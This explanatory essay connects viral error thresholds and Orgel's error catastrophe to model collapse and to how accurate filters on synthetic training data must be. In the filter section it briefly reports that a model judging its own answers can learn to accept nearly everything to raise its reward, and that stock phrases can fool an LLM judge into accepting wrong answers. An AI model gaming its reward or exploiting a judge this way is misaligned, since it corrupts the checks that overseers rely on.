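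For a large population on the multiplicative landscape, the calculation is short. At the balance between mutation and selection, average fitness is e^(−U) times that of a mutation-free individual. The value of s drops out because milder mutations accumulate in larger numbers. If a mutation-free individual leaves R offspring, the average individual leaves R·e^(−U), and the population dies out when

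R·e^(−U) < 1, or U > ln(R)

With R = 10, the limit is 2.3 harmful mutations per offspring, and with R = 100 it is 4.6. The limit does not depend on population size. With R = 2 it is 0.69, so the population with U = 1 in the meltdown example would die out even if it were infinitely large. At U = 0.27, which Lansch‐Justen and colleagues also simulated, the population is below the limit, so only the ratchet can drive it to extinction.

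Since R depends on the environment as well as the virus, we cannot predict from the mutation rate alone whether a virus will survive. Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke also found that mutations accumulate in the same way whether a large population is stable or declining, so lethal mutagenesis involves no runaway increase in errors.

A population can die out this way without an error threshold. The multiplicative landscape has no threshold, yet a population on it dies out when U exceeds ln(R). Bull and colleagues give a simpler example in which every mutation is lethal, so no inferior type can replace the best one, but the population can still die out.

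Even where an error threshold exists, a population can die out before the mutation rate reaches it. Baake and Gabriel describe simulations by Malarz and Tiggemann on a single-peak landscape with a population that could shrink. The population died out at a mutation rate below the error threshold, except under unrealistic assumptions about the number of offspring.

### What the virus experiments showed

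RNA viruses are good candidates for lethal mutagenesis because they already mutate at a high rate. Lansch‐Justen and colleagues cite an estimate of two to three mutations per copied genome for influenza A. The mutagenic drugs resemble the building blocks of RNA, so a virus incorporates them into its genome, and its copying enzyme later misreads them.

Such drugs can eliminate viruses in the laboratory. Early studies used them on cells infected with poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus. *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, on virology.ws, describes the results as the first clues that RNA viruses live close to their error threshold. In the experiments that Baake and Gabriel reviewed, viruses did not survive mutation rates more than two to three times their natural level. According to *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* (2012), a two-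 to threefold increase also ended HIV infection in cell cultures.

In an experiment reported by The New York Times (2010), researchers predicted that a mutagenic drug would drive T7, a virus that infects bacteria, into decline. After 200 generations with the drug, the virus instead replicated 90% faster than its ancestors. Matuszewski and colleagues write that recent tests have largely failed to match the theory's predictions, even qualitatively. They suspect this is because the original theory leaves out beneficial mutations and assumes that all harmful mutations do equal, independent damage.

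Researchers also disagree about what the successful experiments show. *Potential Benefits of Sequential Inhibitor-Mutagen Treatments of RNA Virus Infections* (2009) treats extinction as the expected result of pushing a virus past its error threshold, and *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection* (2018) uses "lethal mutagenesis" and "error catastrophe" as synonyms.

Bull and colleagues object that an error catastrophe, unlike extinction, leaves a population behind, and *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (2011) makes the same distinction. According to the HIV paper, the poliovirus result is an error catastrophe, but the evidence from HIV is inconclusive. Defective genomes can use up a cell's resources and destroy the virus at a mutation rate below the error threshold.

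Bull and colleagues have the better argument, because the disappearance of a virus shows only that it failed to replace itself. To demonstrate an error catastrophe, researchers would have to find a surviving population in which a type less harmed by mutation had displaced the fittest type. To demonstrate lethal mutagenesis, they would need to measure the mutation rate across the whole genome and count how many viral offspring from each infected cell go on to infect another cell. Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke consider counting these offspring especially difficult.

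### When the copier is itself a copy

In all these models, the chance of a new mutation does not depend on how many mutations the parent carries. Orgel's 1963 theory described a process in which errors make further errors more likely. Cells build proteins using enzymes and other components that are themselves proteins. If some of these components are faulty, they make more mistakes, including in the next set of protein-making components. Orgel argued that errors would therefore increase until the cell died, and he proposed this as a cause of ageing. Biologists called this outcome an error catastrophe, and later used the same term for crossing Eigen's threshold.

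In a correction published in 1970, Orgel accepted that this runaway growth was not inevitable. In its simplest form, the argument uses a linear map. Let e be the error rate of the current machinery and e′ that of the machinery it produces:

e′ = a + b·e

Here a is the error rate that flawless machinery would produce, and b measures how strongly existing errors cause new ones. Starting from flawless machinery, the error rate after n rounds is a(1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹). If b is below 1, each term is smaller than the last and the error settles at a/(1 − b). Otherwise it grows without limit, at least until it is so high that the linear form no longer applies. With a = 0.1%:

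| Feedback (b) | Error after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.65% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.0% | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 44% | grows without limit |

The threshold is b = 1, where b is the factor by which the effect of damage is multiplied each round. With b = 0.5, the effect of a sudden burst of damage halves every round. A cell's starting error doesn't affect which side of the threshold it is on. In Eigen's model, offspring inherit the errors in a sequence, but the copying error rate stays fixed. In Orgel's model, the error rate also changes from round to round, because the copier itself is copied.

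The starting error does matter if badly damaged machinery makes disproportionately more mistakes. Suppose e′ = 0.001 + 0.5e + 10e². This map has a stable fixed point at an error rate of about 0.2% and an unstable one at about 4.8%. The unstable point is a threshold for the starting error, as in the majority-vote example. A cell that starts below it recovers, while one that starts above it deteriorates until it fails.

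Experiments did not support Orgel's theory as an explanation of ageing. Edelmann and Gallant (1977) grew bacteria with streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes cells misread instructions for building proteins. The error rate rose and then levelled off, as the linear map predicts when b is below 1. Harley and colleagues (1980) looked for errors in the proteins of human fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that normally divide only a limited number of times in culture. Older cultures made no more errors than younger ones.

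Lynch and Gabriel analysed fibroblast data to estimate the damage from accumulating mutations. In cultures from four species, the cells' capacity to divide fell by 0.4 percentage points (human) to 2 points (mouse) per population doubling. The decline was roughly linear, whereas runaway errors should make it accelerate. This is only weak evidence against Orgel's hypothesis, because the measurements were scattered and did not include errors in proteins. Biologists have since traced the limit on division in human fibroblasts mainly to the shortening of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes.

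## What happens when a model trains on its own output without selection?

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output follows Orgel's linear map, e′ = a + b·e, with the feedback b exactly 1. The next model imitates right and wrong answers alike, so on average all of the error carries over. Only drift and any new mistakes that training adds can change the model.

### Why diversity shrinks

Chance alone eventually ruins a model that trains on its own output without selection. We can treat the model as a list of possible outputs, each with a probability. In each round, the model produces n outputs, and each output's probability in the next model is its share of that sample. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyse this process in a simplified language model, where the outputs are the words that can follow a given context.

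Let diversity, D, be the probability that two random outputs differ. Drawing two outputs from the next model amounts to picking two entries from the sample, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same entry and the outputs are identical. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the current model, which differ with probability D. On average, therefore,

D_next = (1 − 1/n)·D

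With n = 1,000, the model loses half of its diversity after about 693 rounds and 90% after about 2,300. A larger sample slows the loss proportionally but never stops it.

Rare outputs go first. An output with a share of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, since (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 0.37. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot return. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long such outputs last. In a large sample, the survival of a rare output depends on how many times it occurred in the original data and hardly at all on the size of that data. Their formula gives these chances of survival:

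| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

Drift also determines what happens to errors. In the earlier example, with a starting error rate of 0.40 and n = 1,000, the error rate in each run drifts until the answers are all right or all wrong, which takes about 1,350 rounds on average. Drift doesn't change the average error rate over many runs, so 40% of the runs must end with only wrong answers. With a starting error rate of 0.01, 1% would. A lower starting error rate makes this outcome less likely, but there is no error rate at which the loop switches from improving the model to degrading it.

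Population geneticists have studied this process since the 1930s as the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the one before. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare words to variants of a gene, and the loss of all words but one to one variant taking over the population. Genetic diversity shrinks by the same factor, with the number of gene copies in place of n. Muller's ratchet also depends on this kind of chance, but selection works against it in that case.

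The practical risk depends on the kind of loss, because rare facts can disappear long before total collapse. Seddik and colleagues prove that the average time until a single output remains is between roughly n and n² rounds, and in their simulations it is close to n. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that public text amounts to about a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Taken literally, the simple model implies that developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a fact with ten mentions has an 82% chance of vanishing within 100 rounds (see the table), however large the rest of the corpus is. A real network reduces this loss somewhat, because it usually gives some probability to text that was missing from its training data.

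### Three sources of error and an early experiment

The term "model collapse" became widely known through Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They trace both to three sources of error:

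- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. It is the only error in the calculation above, and it disappears as the sample grows.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model cannot represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe data with two peaks. On its own it does damage only once, because the next bell curve can fit the output of the first one perfectly.
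- **Functional approximation error** comes from the learning procedure, for example from the choice of training objective. More data does not remove it.

Learning errors can push the model in the same direction every round. When they do, they act like the term a in Orgel's map, and with a feedback of 1 they add up to 100a after 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran an experiment on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with only 125 million parameters that is now mainly of historical interest. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely possible next tokens. Training on real Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation for each 64-token block of the text, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

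Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in models that saw no original text in later rounds. It rose only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original text, though these models also trained for twice as many passes over the data. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

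The results show less of a collapse than the title suggests. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in an earlier version of the experiment rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which follows several continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. This favours common phrases over rare ones in every round, so some of the damage probably came from this selection rather than from resampling alone.

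### When generation settings act as selection

Yoon and colleagues studied this kind of unintended selection in Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text prompts into images. In each round, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the images from the previous round, then generated a new set from the same prompts. Image quality began to fall in the third round, and the images were unrecognisable two or three rounds later. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and rises as image quality falls. FID roughly doubled over six rounds across a wide range of training settings.

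The guidance scale, which controls how closely the images follow the prompt, was the most influential setting. A low scale made the images blurrier each round, while a high one produced garish colours and repeating patterns. The best value was about 2.5 for drawings and handwriting and 1.5 for photographs. A common default of 7.5 produced slightly better images in the first round, but quality then declined much faster.

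To explain this, Yoon and colleagues borrowed the theory that breeders use for quantitative traits, such as height or milk yield. The trait here is the amount of fine detail in an image. Under the breeder's equation,

mean_next − mean = h²·(mean_selected − mean)

where h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. A guidance scale of 7.5 behaves as if only the 5% of images with the most detail had offspring, and a scale of 1.0 as if only the 30% with the least detail did. In this model the average shifts by about the same amount every round, while the spread settles at a constant level because each round adds new random variation. Drift does the reverse: it shrinks the spread and gives the average no preferred direction.

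The model's curves follow the measured detail closely over six rounds. But the selection percentages were not measured independently of those curves, so the match shows only that selection could explain the decline. If it does, calculations based on drift alone greatly underestimate how fast such a loop deteriorates.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

The resampling calculation assumes that each round discards all earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers don't delete existing data after training a model. New output is normally added to the old data, which changes the result.

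The difference is easy to calculate for a bell curve. If the real data have variance σ² and each round contributes n samples, the first model's estimate of the centre has an average squared error of σ²/n. Each later model that trains only on n samples from the previous one adds a sampling error of the same size, so the average squared error after t rounds is tσ²/n.

If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pool in round t. Its sampling error therefore moves the centre only 1/t as far and adds σ²/(nt²) to the squared error. The total is

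(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6)(σ²/n)

Since π²/6 is about 1.64, the squared error never rises more than 64% above that of the first model, even though no new real data arrives. After 100 rounds it is 1.63 times the first model's error, compared with 100 times under replacement. The same sum applies to diversity in the resampling model. With n = 1,000, an accumulating loop loses only about 0.16% of its diversity, however long it runs. Turgeman and Tirer prove more generally that the squared error never exceeds twice its initial value, whatever the batch sizes.

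Shumailov and colleagues proved that, under replacement, the bell curve's width shrinks to zero while its average distance from the truth grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the distance grows because the centre wanders, not because the tails disappear. Suresh and colleagues show that the centre stops wandering in any single run, because a narrower curve produces smaller steps. The average distance keeps growing only because of increasingly rare runs in which the curve happens to widen before it narrows.

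Accumulating data makes the training set grow every round, so each round takes more compute. Keeping all the data but training on a random part of it takes less. Seddik and colleagues simulated this with only ten samples per round, and just one of 100 runs had collapsed to a single output after 500 rounds. Training only on output from the last few models delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

Some researchers doubt that accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that it only delays collapse, and Yoon and colleagues saw their images deteriorate even when they kept all earlier ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the guarantees for accumulation depend on regularity conditions, which are assumptions about how smoothly the model responds to its data.

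Learning errors can explain the disagreement, because the π²/6 bound covers only sampling error. If training shifts every model by the same amount a, the total shift after t rounds of an accumulating loop is a(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t). This sum has no upper limit, so accumulation only delays the damage from a consistent bias. But the sum grows slowly, reaching 5.2a after 100 rounds, compared with 100a under replacement.

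### Mixing in real data

Now let a share s of every round's training data be fresh real data, while the rest comes from the current model. The real examples do not inherit the model's error, so the feedback falls from 1 to 1 − s. For the bell curve, with a total of n new samples per round and no accumulation, the squared error settles at

σ²/[n·s(2 − s)]

| Next model trains on | Squared error in the long run, as a multiple of the first model's |
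|---|---|
| Newest output only | grows without limit |
| Newest output with 1% fresh real data | 50 |
| Newest output with 10% fresh real data | 5.3 |
| Newest output with 50% fresh real data | 1.3 |
| All data so far, with no new real data | at most 1.64 |

More real data lowers the error smoothly, and any share above zero keeps it finite, so the only threshold is at s = 0. The bottom row shows that keeping old data can lower the error more than adding a little new data.

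Model output can even be useful in such a mixture. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Hengzhi He and colleagues that the best weight for the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. For a bell curve with equal batches of real and generated data, this weighting reduces the squared error to 0.618 of what the real batch alone would give. The generated data helps because the previous model retains some information from earlier real batches, though keeping those batches would work better.

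For more complicated models, the best-known guarantee comes from Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. In their loop, every round continues training the previous model on the same real dataset plus newly generated data. With unlimited samples, the loop is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

- λ is the number of generated examples per real example.
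- ε is the distance between the real data distribution and the best approximation that this type of model can represent.
- α is the curvature of the training objective at that best model, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away.
- L is the fastest rate at which this curvature can change from one data point to another.

If the condition holds, a model that starts close enough to the best one converges to it. For a model type that can represent the data perfectly, ε is 0 and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so more than two thirds of the training data must be real. The proof also assumes that Lε is smaller than α, so the required real share never exceeds four fifths.

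This condition guarantees stability, but a loop that violates it can still be stable. For example, the bell curve's feedback is λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any finite λ, so with unlimited samples the curve returns to the true centre even when there are 99 generated examples per real one.

Bertrand and colleagues' experiments also went beyond the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one diffusion model remained stable for every ratio up to λ = 1, but on a set of faces the same type of model was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Every model that trained only on its own output diverged. Schaeffer and colleagues add that leading developers do not start each new model from the previous one's parameters, so the theorem does not describe how they train.

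A result by Seddik and colleagues needs the same caution. Their bound guarantees that a language model stays close to its first version only if the amount of generated data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real data. But their exact formula shows that, when the real dataset is large, diversity stays near its original level even with far more generated data than real data. The strict limit results from a loose bound and is not evidence of where collapse begins.

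### Why a small synthetic share can still hurt

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as finding that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, even a very small amount of synthetic data can cause collapse.

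This result and the finding that any fixed share of real data is enough can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Suppose 1% of a training set is synthetic data from a source that never improves and whose average is wrong by half a standard deviation. The mixture's average is then off by 0.005 standard deviations, however much data there is. With fewer than 40,000 examples, sampling error is larger than this, and the synthetic data hardly matters. With 4 million examples, sampling error falls to 0.0005, and the synthetic data makes the total error about ten times larger than it would be without it. Past that point, adding more of the same mixture barely reduces the error.

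In the loops of the previous sections, by contrast, the model that generates the synthetic data is refitted each round, so the data improves when the model does. Those results are about whether errors grow over many rounds, whereas the strong-collapse result is about whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows. A loop can be stable even if most of its additional data does little to improve the model.

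Both failures are called "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some are about the model's average error and differ on whether it must merely rise, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others are about the distribution, such as vanishing variety, lost rare cases or invented content, and one is about the rate at which more data improves the model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) words it differently, as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give.

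Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment that trained an image model on its own output, FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because quality had fallen. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and, because the decline had stopped, concluded that accumulating data had avoided collapse.

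Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on accumulating data to lose some rare cases, but not to suffer a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so they are not neutral in this dispute. But their forecast fits the calculations above, in which average error is easy to keep bounded but a model can easily lose rare items.

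### How much outside data is enough

For an accumulating loop, Turgeman and Tirer give an exact condition for convergence in the bell-curve case. Each round contributes the share of real data in its new batch times that batch's weight in the whole pool. The model converges on the true distribution if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit.

With equal batches, the weight in round t is about 1/t. Any fixed share of real data is enough for the loop to reach the truth, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A rate of 1/ln t is slow enough, but 1/√t is too fast. If the share shrinks too fast, the loop never reaches the truth, though the squared error stays within twice its initial value.

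Passing the test may be of little practical use. If 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error eventually takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, the error first rose by 25% at a generated share of 90%, and by 62% at 99%, before falling. A pool of a million examples, 5% to 10% of them real, was only about as informative as a thousandth of those real examples alone. Telling real data from generated data would therefore be valuable, but Turgeman and Tirer consider reliable detection an open problem.

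They also trained an image model on CIFAR-10 in this way. FID was better than its initial value in every round as long as the new batches contained some real data. When most of each batch was generated, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. With no real data, FID never improved, though it remained bounded.

Learning errors are a likely reason. If training adds an error a each round and a share s of the new data is real, a loop that replaces its data follows Orgel's map with b = 1 − s. Its error settles at a/s. An accumulating loop settles at the same level, but more slowly. With a = 0.01, the error settles at 0.02 when 50% of the new data is real and at 0.10 when 10% is real.

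This would also explain why small shares of real data fail to prevent degradation in some experiments. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model that received 10% fresh data each round drifted steadily away from the true distribution. Yoon and colleagues mixed in 90% real images, which slowed the decline more than almost any other change they tried, but FID still doubled in six rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also describes a high enough share of real data as critical for stability.

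Without selection, the threshold is a minimum share of real data in the training data, not a maximum error rate for the model. If sampling is the only source of error, the threshold is zero, so any steady supply of real data prevents unlimited decline. If training also adds an error a each round and the developer can tolerate a total error of T, the share of real data has to be at least a/T. For example, if training adds one percentage point of error per round, keeping the total at five points requires 20% real data, and keeping it at two requires 50%.

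## How accurate must a filter on synthetic data be?

A filter adds the selection that the loops in the previous section lacked, but real filters reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob et al., 2024) calculates how many such mistakes one round of training can tolerate. In its set-up, a generator gives each input one of two labels and is wrong with probability p. The filter accepts a share φ of the correctly labelled examples (its true-positive rate) and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones (its false-positive rate). A new model then trains only on the accepted examples.

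### The breakdown point

Out of N examples, (1 − p)φN correct ones and pψN wrong ones get through. With unlimited data, training succeeds if the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones:

(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point, p*, an error threshold for the generator. Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and p* is 0.5, as in the majority vote. With a perfect filter, ψ is 0 and p* is 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is accurate enough.

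Suppose the generator errs 60% of the time and produces 1,000 answers, 400 of them correct:

| Filter | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Breakdown point | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 0.5 | fails |
| Keeps 80% of correct, 30% of wrong | 320 | 180 | 0.727 | succeeds |
| Keeps 80% of correct, 60% of wrong | 320 | 360 | 0.571 | fails |

The last filter fails even though its J is 0.2, whereas any positive J lowered the error in the earlier filter example. In that example, the next model reproduced the accepted answers in the proportions in which they occurred. With the last filter, such a model's error would fall from 60% to 53% in one round and to 46% in the next. The model in Feng and colleagues' theory instead learns whichever label is most common, so a single round in which most accepted labels are wrong is enough to ruin it.

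The breakdown point depends on the ratio of ψ to φ, whereas J is their difference. A filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, as does one that keeps 55% and 5%, but their breakdown points are 0.69 and 0.92. The language-model judge in the MATH-500 example has a breakdown point of 0.71. Gupta and Joshi also report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. These rates give it a breakdown point of 0.97.

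Combining filters can help if their mistakes are independent. Two independent filters that each keep 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones would together keep 64% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. This raises the breakdown point to 0.64, so the generator with a 60% error rate becomes usable. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

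The false-positive rate can also change with what the generator writes. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the rate of one judge, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6% on average. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, its breakdown point on such outputs would be only 0.55. A model that judges its own answers during training is at particular risk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how such a model can come to accept almost everything, because doing so raises its reward just as giving better answers does. Both φ and ψ then approach 1, and the breakdown point moves back toward 0.5.

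### Why accuracy jumps from 100% to 0%

Feng and colleagues' new model reaches 100% accuracy below the breakdown point and 0% above it. The model is a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between two clouds of points. Each correctly labelled example pulls the boundary towards the right orientation and each wrongly labelled one pulls it the opposite way, so the net pull is proportional to (1 − p)φ − pψ.

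The classifier's answers depend on which side of the boundary it assigns to each class, not on how strongly the training examples favored that assignment. With unlimited data, random variation averages out, so even the smallest surplus of correct examples produces the right boundary. If wrong examples outnumber correct ones by any amount, the boundary stays in the same place but its two sides are swapped, which makes every answer wrong. Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, which is right only about 94% of the time in the simulations because the two classes overlap.

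The drop to zero also requires that there are only two labels, so that all wrong labels agree. If there were four labels and the generator spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong ones, the correct label would remain the most common until p reached 0.75, even without a filter.

When the generator's error rate is near the breakdown point, a small filtered dataset can contain more wrong answers than correct ones by chance. Suppose the filter keeps 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the error rate is 0.70, just below the breakdown point of 0.727. From 1,000 answers, the filter keeps 240 correct and 210 wrong ones on average, but there is about an 8% chance that it keeps more wrong ones than correct ones. With 100,000 answers, that chance is practically zero.

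*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of input features. The breakdown point stays the same, but accuracy declines smoothly and passes through 50% there. The decline becomes a sharp jump in the limit as the number of examples per feature goes to infinity.

They also allow for real data in the mixture. When data is plentiful, each real example counts as one more correct answer that passed the filter. The failing filter in the table, which passes 320 correct and 360 wrong answers, therefore needs just over 40 real examples for every 1,000 generated ones. Unfiltered data needs more than 200.

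El Firdoussi and colleagues tested filters by fine-tuning the language model Falcon 2 11B to prefer safe responses. They combined 5,000 human preference pairs with up to 35,000 synthetic ones and swapped the safe and unsafe responses in 10% or 50% of the synthetic pairs. With a filter that kept 90% of correct pairs and 20% of swapped ones (p* = 0.82), the model became steadily safer as they added synthetic data. With a filter that kept half of each (p* = 0.5), synthetic data lowered performance or helped only in very large amounts.

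In El Firdoussi and colleagues' theory, a mismatch between the generator's questions and real ones lowers accuracy even when every label is correct. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that the generator's size affected the fine-tuned model more than filtering did.

Adding more filtered data can also hurt performance. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the weakest filter gave its best results with about 10,000 examples, and results got worse with more. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports slight declines on two reasoning tasks when a model's self-checked data grew from 20,000 to 40,000 examples, and attributes them to repetition and errors in the checking.

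### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 solved examples to calculate the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if its total error was within 1%.

The model got 20.2% of the matrices right with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of them. But the candidate it rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%, so the model's own confidence did not help identify correct answers.

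They then filtered the greedy answers with a checker that accepted every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without a filter, a new model trained on 10 million answers did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Filters with a higher breakdown point produced better models.

The location of the threshold fits the formula less well. New models began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which Feng and colleagues describe as close to the generator's error rate. But the generator's accuracy was 20.2%, so its error rate was about 0.80. At that rate, the formula allows the filter to accept at most a quarter of the wrong answers, whereas new models improved even when it accepted about half. Models trained on unfiltered data also did not collapse to zero accuracy. With a looser tolerance of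 2%, one of them still reached 60.5%, compared with 66.9% for the generator. A likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues are often near misses in different directions, so they partly cancel out instead of adding up to one shared wrong answer. Outside two-label tasks, the breakdown point seems more useful for ranking filters than for predicting where training will fail.

The benefit of a filter also depends on which model trains on the filtered data. At the 2% tolerance, a new model trained from scratch on a million answers reached 72.1% accuracy when the wrong answers had been removed. The generator, fine-tuned on its own filtered answers, fell to 61.8%, about the same as without a filter (61.6%). Fine-tuning the generator on the best of 50 candidates raised its accuracy to 74.1%.

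Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, offer a possible explanation. They analyse linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, with an exact filter that accepts every answer within δ of the truth. The generator adds random noise to its predictions. If the noise is small, the filter mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, and training on them changes little. With more noise, some answers are closer to the truth than the model's own prediction, and the filter keeps them.

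In this theory, the error left over from the original model is proportional to the fourth power of δ divided by the noise level, as long as δ is much smaller than the noise. Halving δ cuts this error to about a sixteenth but also halves the number of accepted answers. This holds if training updates the whole model. Some fine-tuning methods use less compute by freezing most of the parameters. With these methods, tightening the filter first lowers the error and later raises it, because errors in the frozen part have more effect as the accepted data shrinks.

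In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. One filter kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Training on the eighth that it ranked highest gave a better model than training on all the professional summaries. Two other filters kept the summaries to which a language model assigned the highest probability. One used Llama-2 itself, and the other used a fine-tuned Llama-3.

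Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on the summaries it selected worked no better than training on a random selection. The model trained on Llama-2's own selection outperformed the generator. The measured breakdown points predicted this order. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's ratings were less closely related to the quality of text written by another model. Skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to skill at filtering. It is safer to measure φ and ψ on a sample with known answers, taken from the generator whose output the filter will judge.

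Self-selection worked here because the model could choose which news articles to learn from, including many that were not in its original training data. On eigenvalues, where self-selection failed, the model had to pick the best answer to a given question.

### The cost of rejecting correct answers

Because the breakdown point depends only on ψ/φ, a filter that rejects nearly everything can still score very well by this measure. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied the practical drawbacks of such strictness. They had a language model write programming problems, solutions and tests, then trained a smaller model on 70,000 solutions that passed the tests.

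Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised scores by 3 percentage points, but requiring three or four lowered them again. The stricter filters disproportionately removed hard problems, which were valuable. A training set weighted towards hard problems beat one weighted towards easy problems by 6 points, even though solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests. By comparison, training on passing rather than failing solutions to the same problems raised scores by 3 points.

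That 3-point gap is much smaller than the difference between 100% and 0%, partly because many rejected solutions were fine. Human programmers reviewed a sample, and 49% of the solutions in it that had failed the generated tests passed the reviewers' own tests.

Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on good tests. A lower pass mark reduced scores by half a point with the simplest tests and raised them by up to a point with more thorough ones. Lowering the pass mark lets in more correct and more wrong solutions, so it helps only if the tests still catch most of the wrong ones.

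### Where repeated filtering leads

The breakdown point describes a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when every round trains only on the accepted output of the previous model. It also uses linear regression, but its filter has only an estimate of the true weights and accepts an answer if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. The distance between the filter's estimate and the true weights is its bias, Δ.

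In the first round, the filter discards answers that lie far from its estimate. This removes some of the model's random error but also pulls the model towards the filter's estimate. The model improves if the reduction in random error outweighs the effect of the pull. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the filter's estimate by a factor below 1, so over many rounds the pull has the larger effect. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, so that sampling error disappears, the model converges on the filter's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

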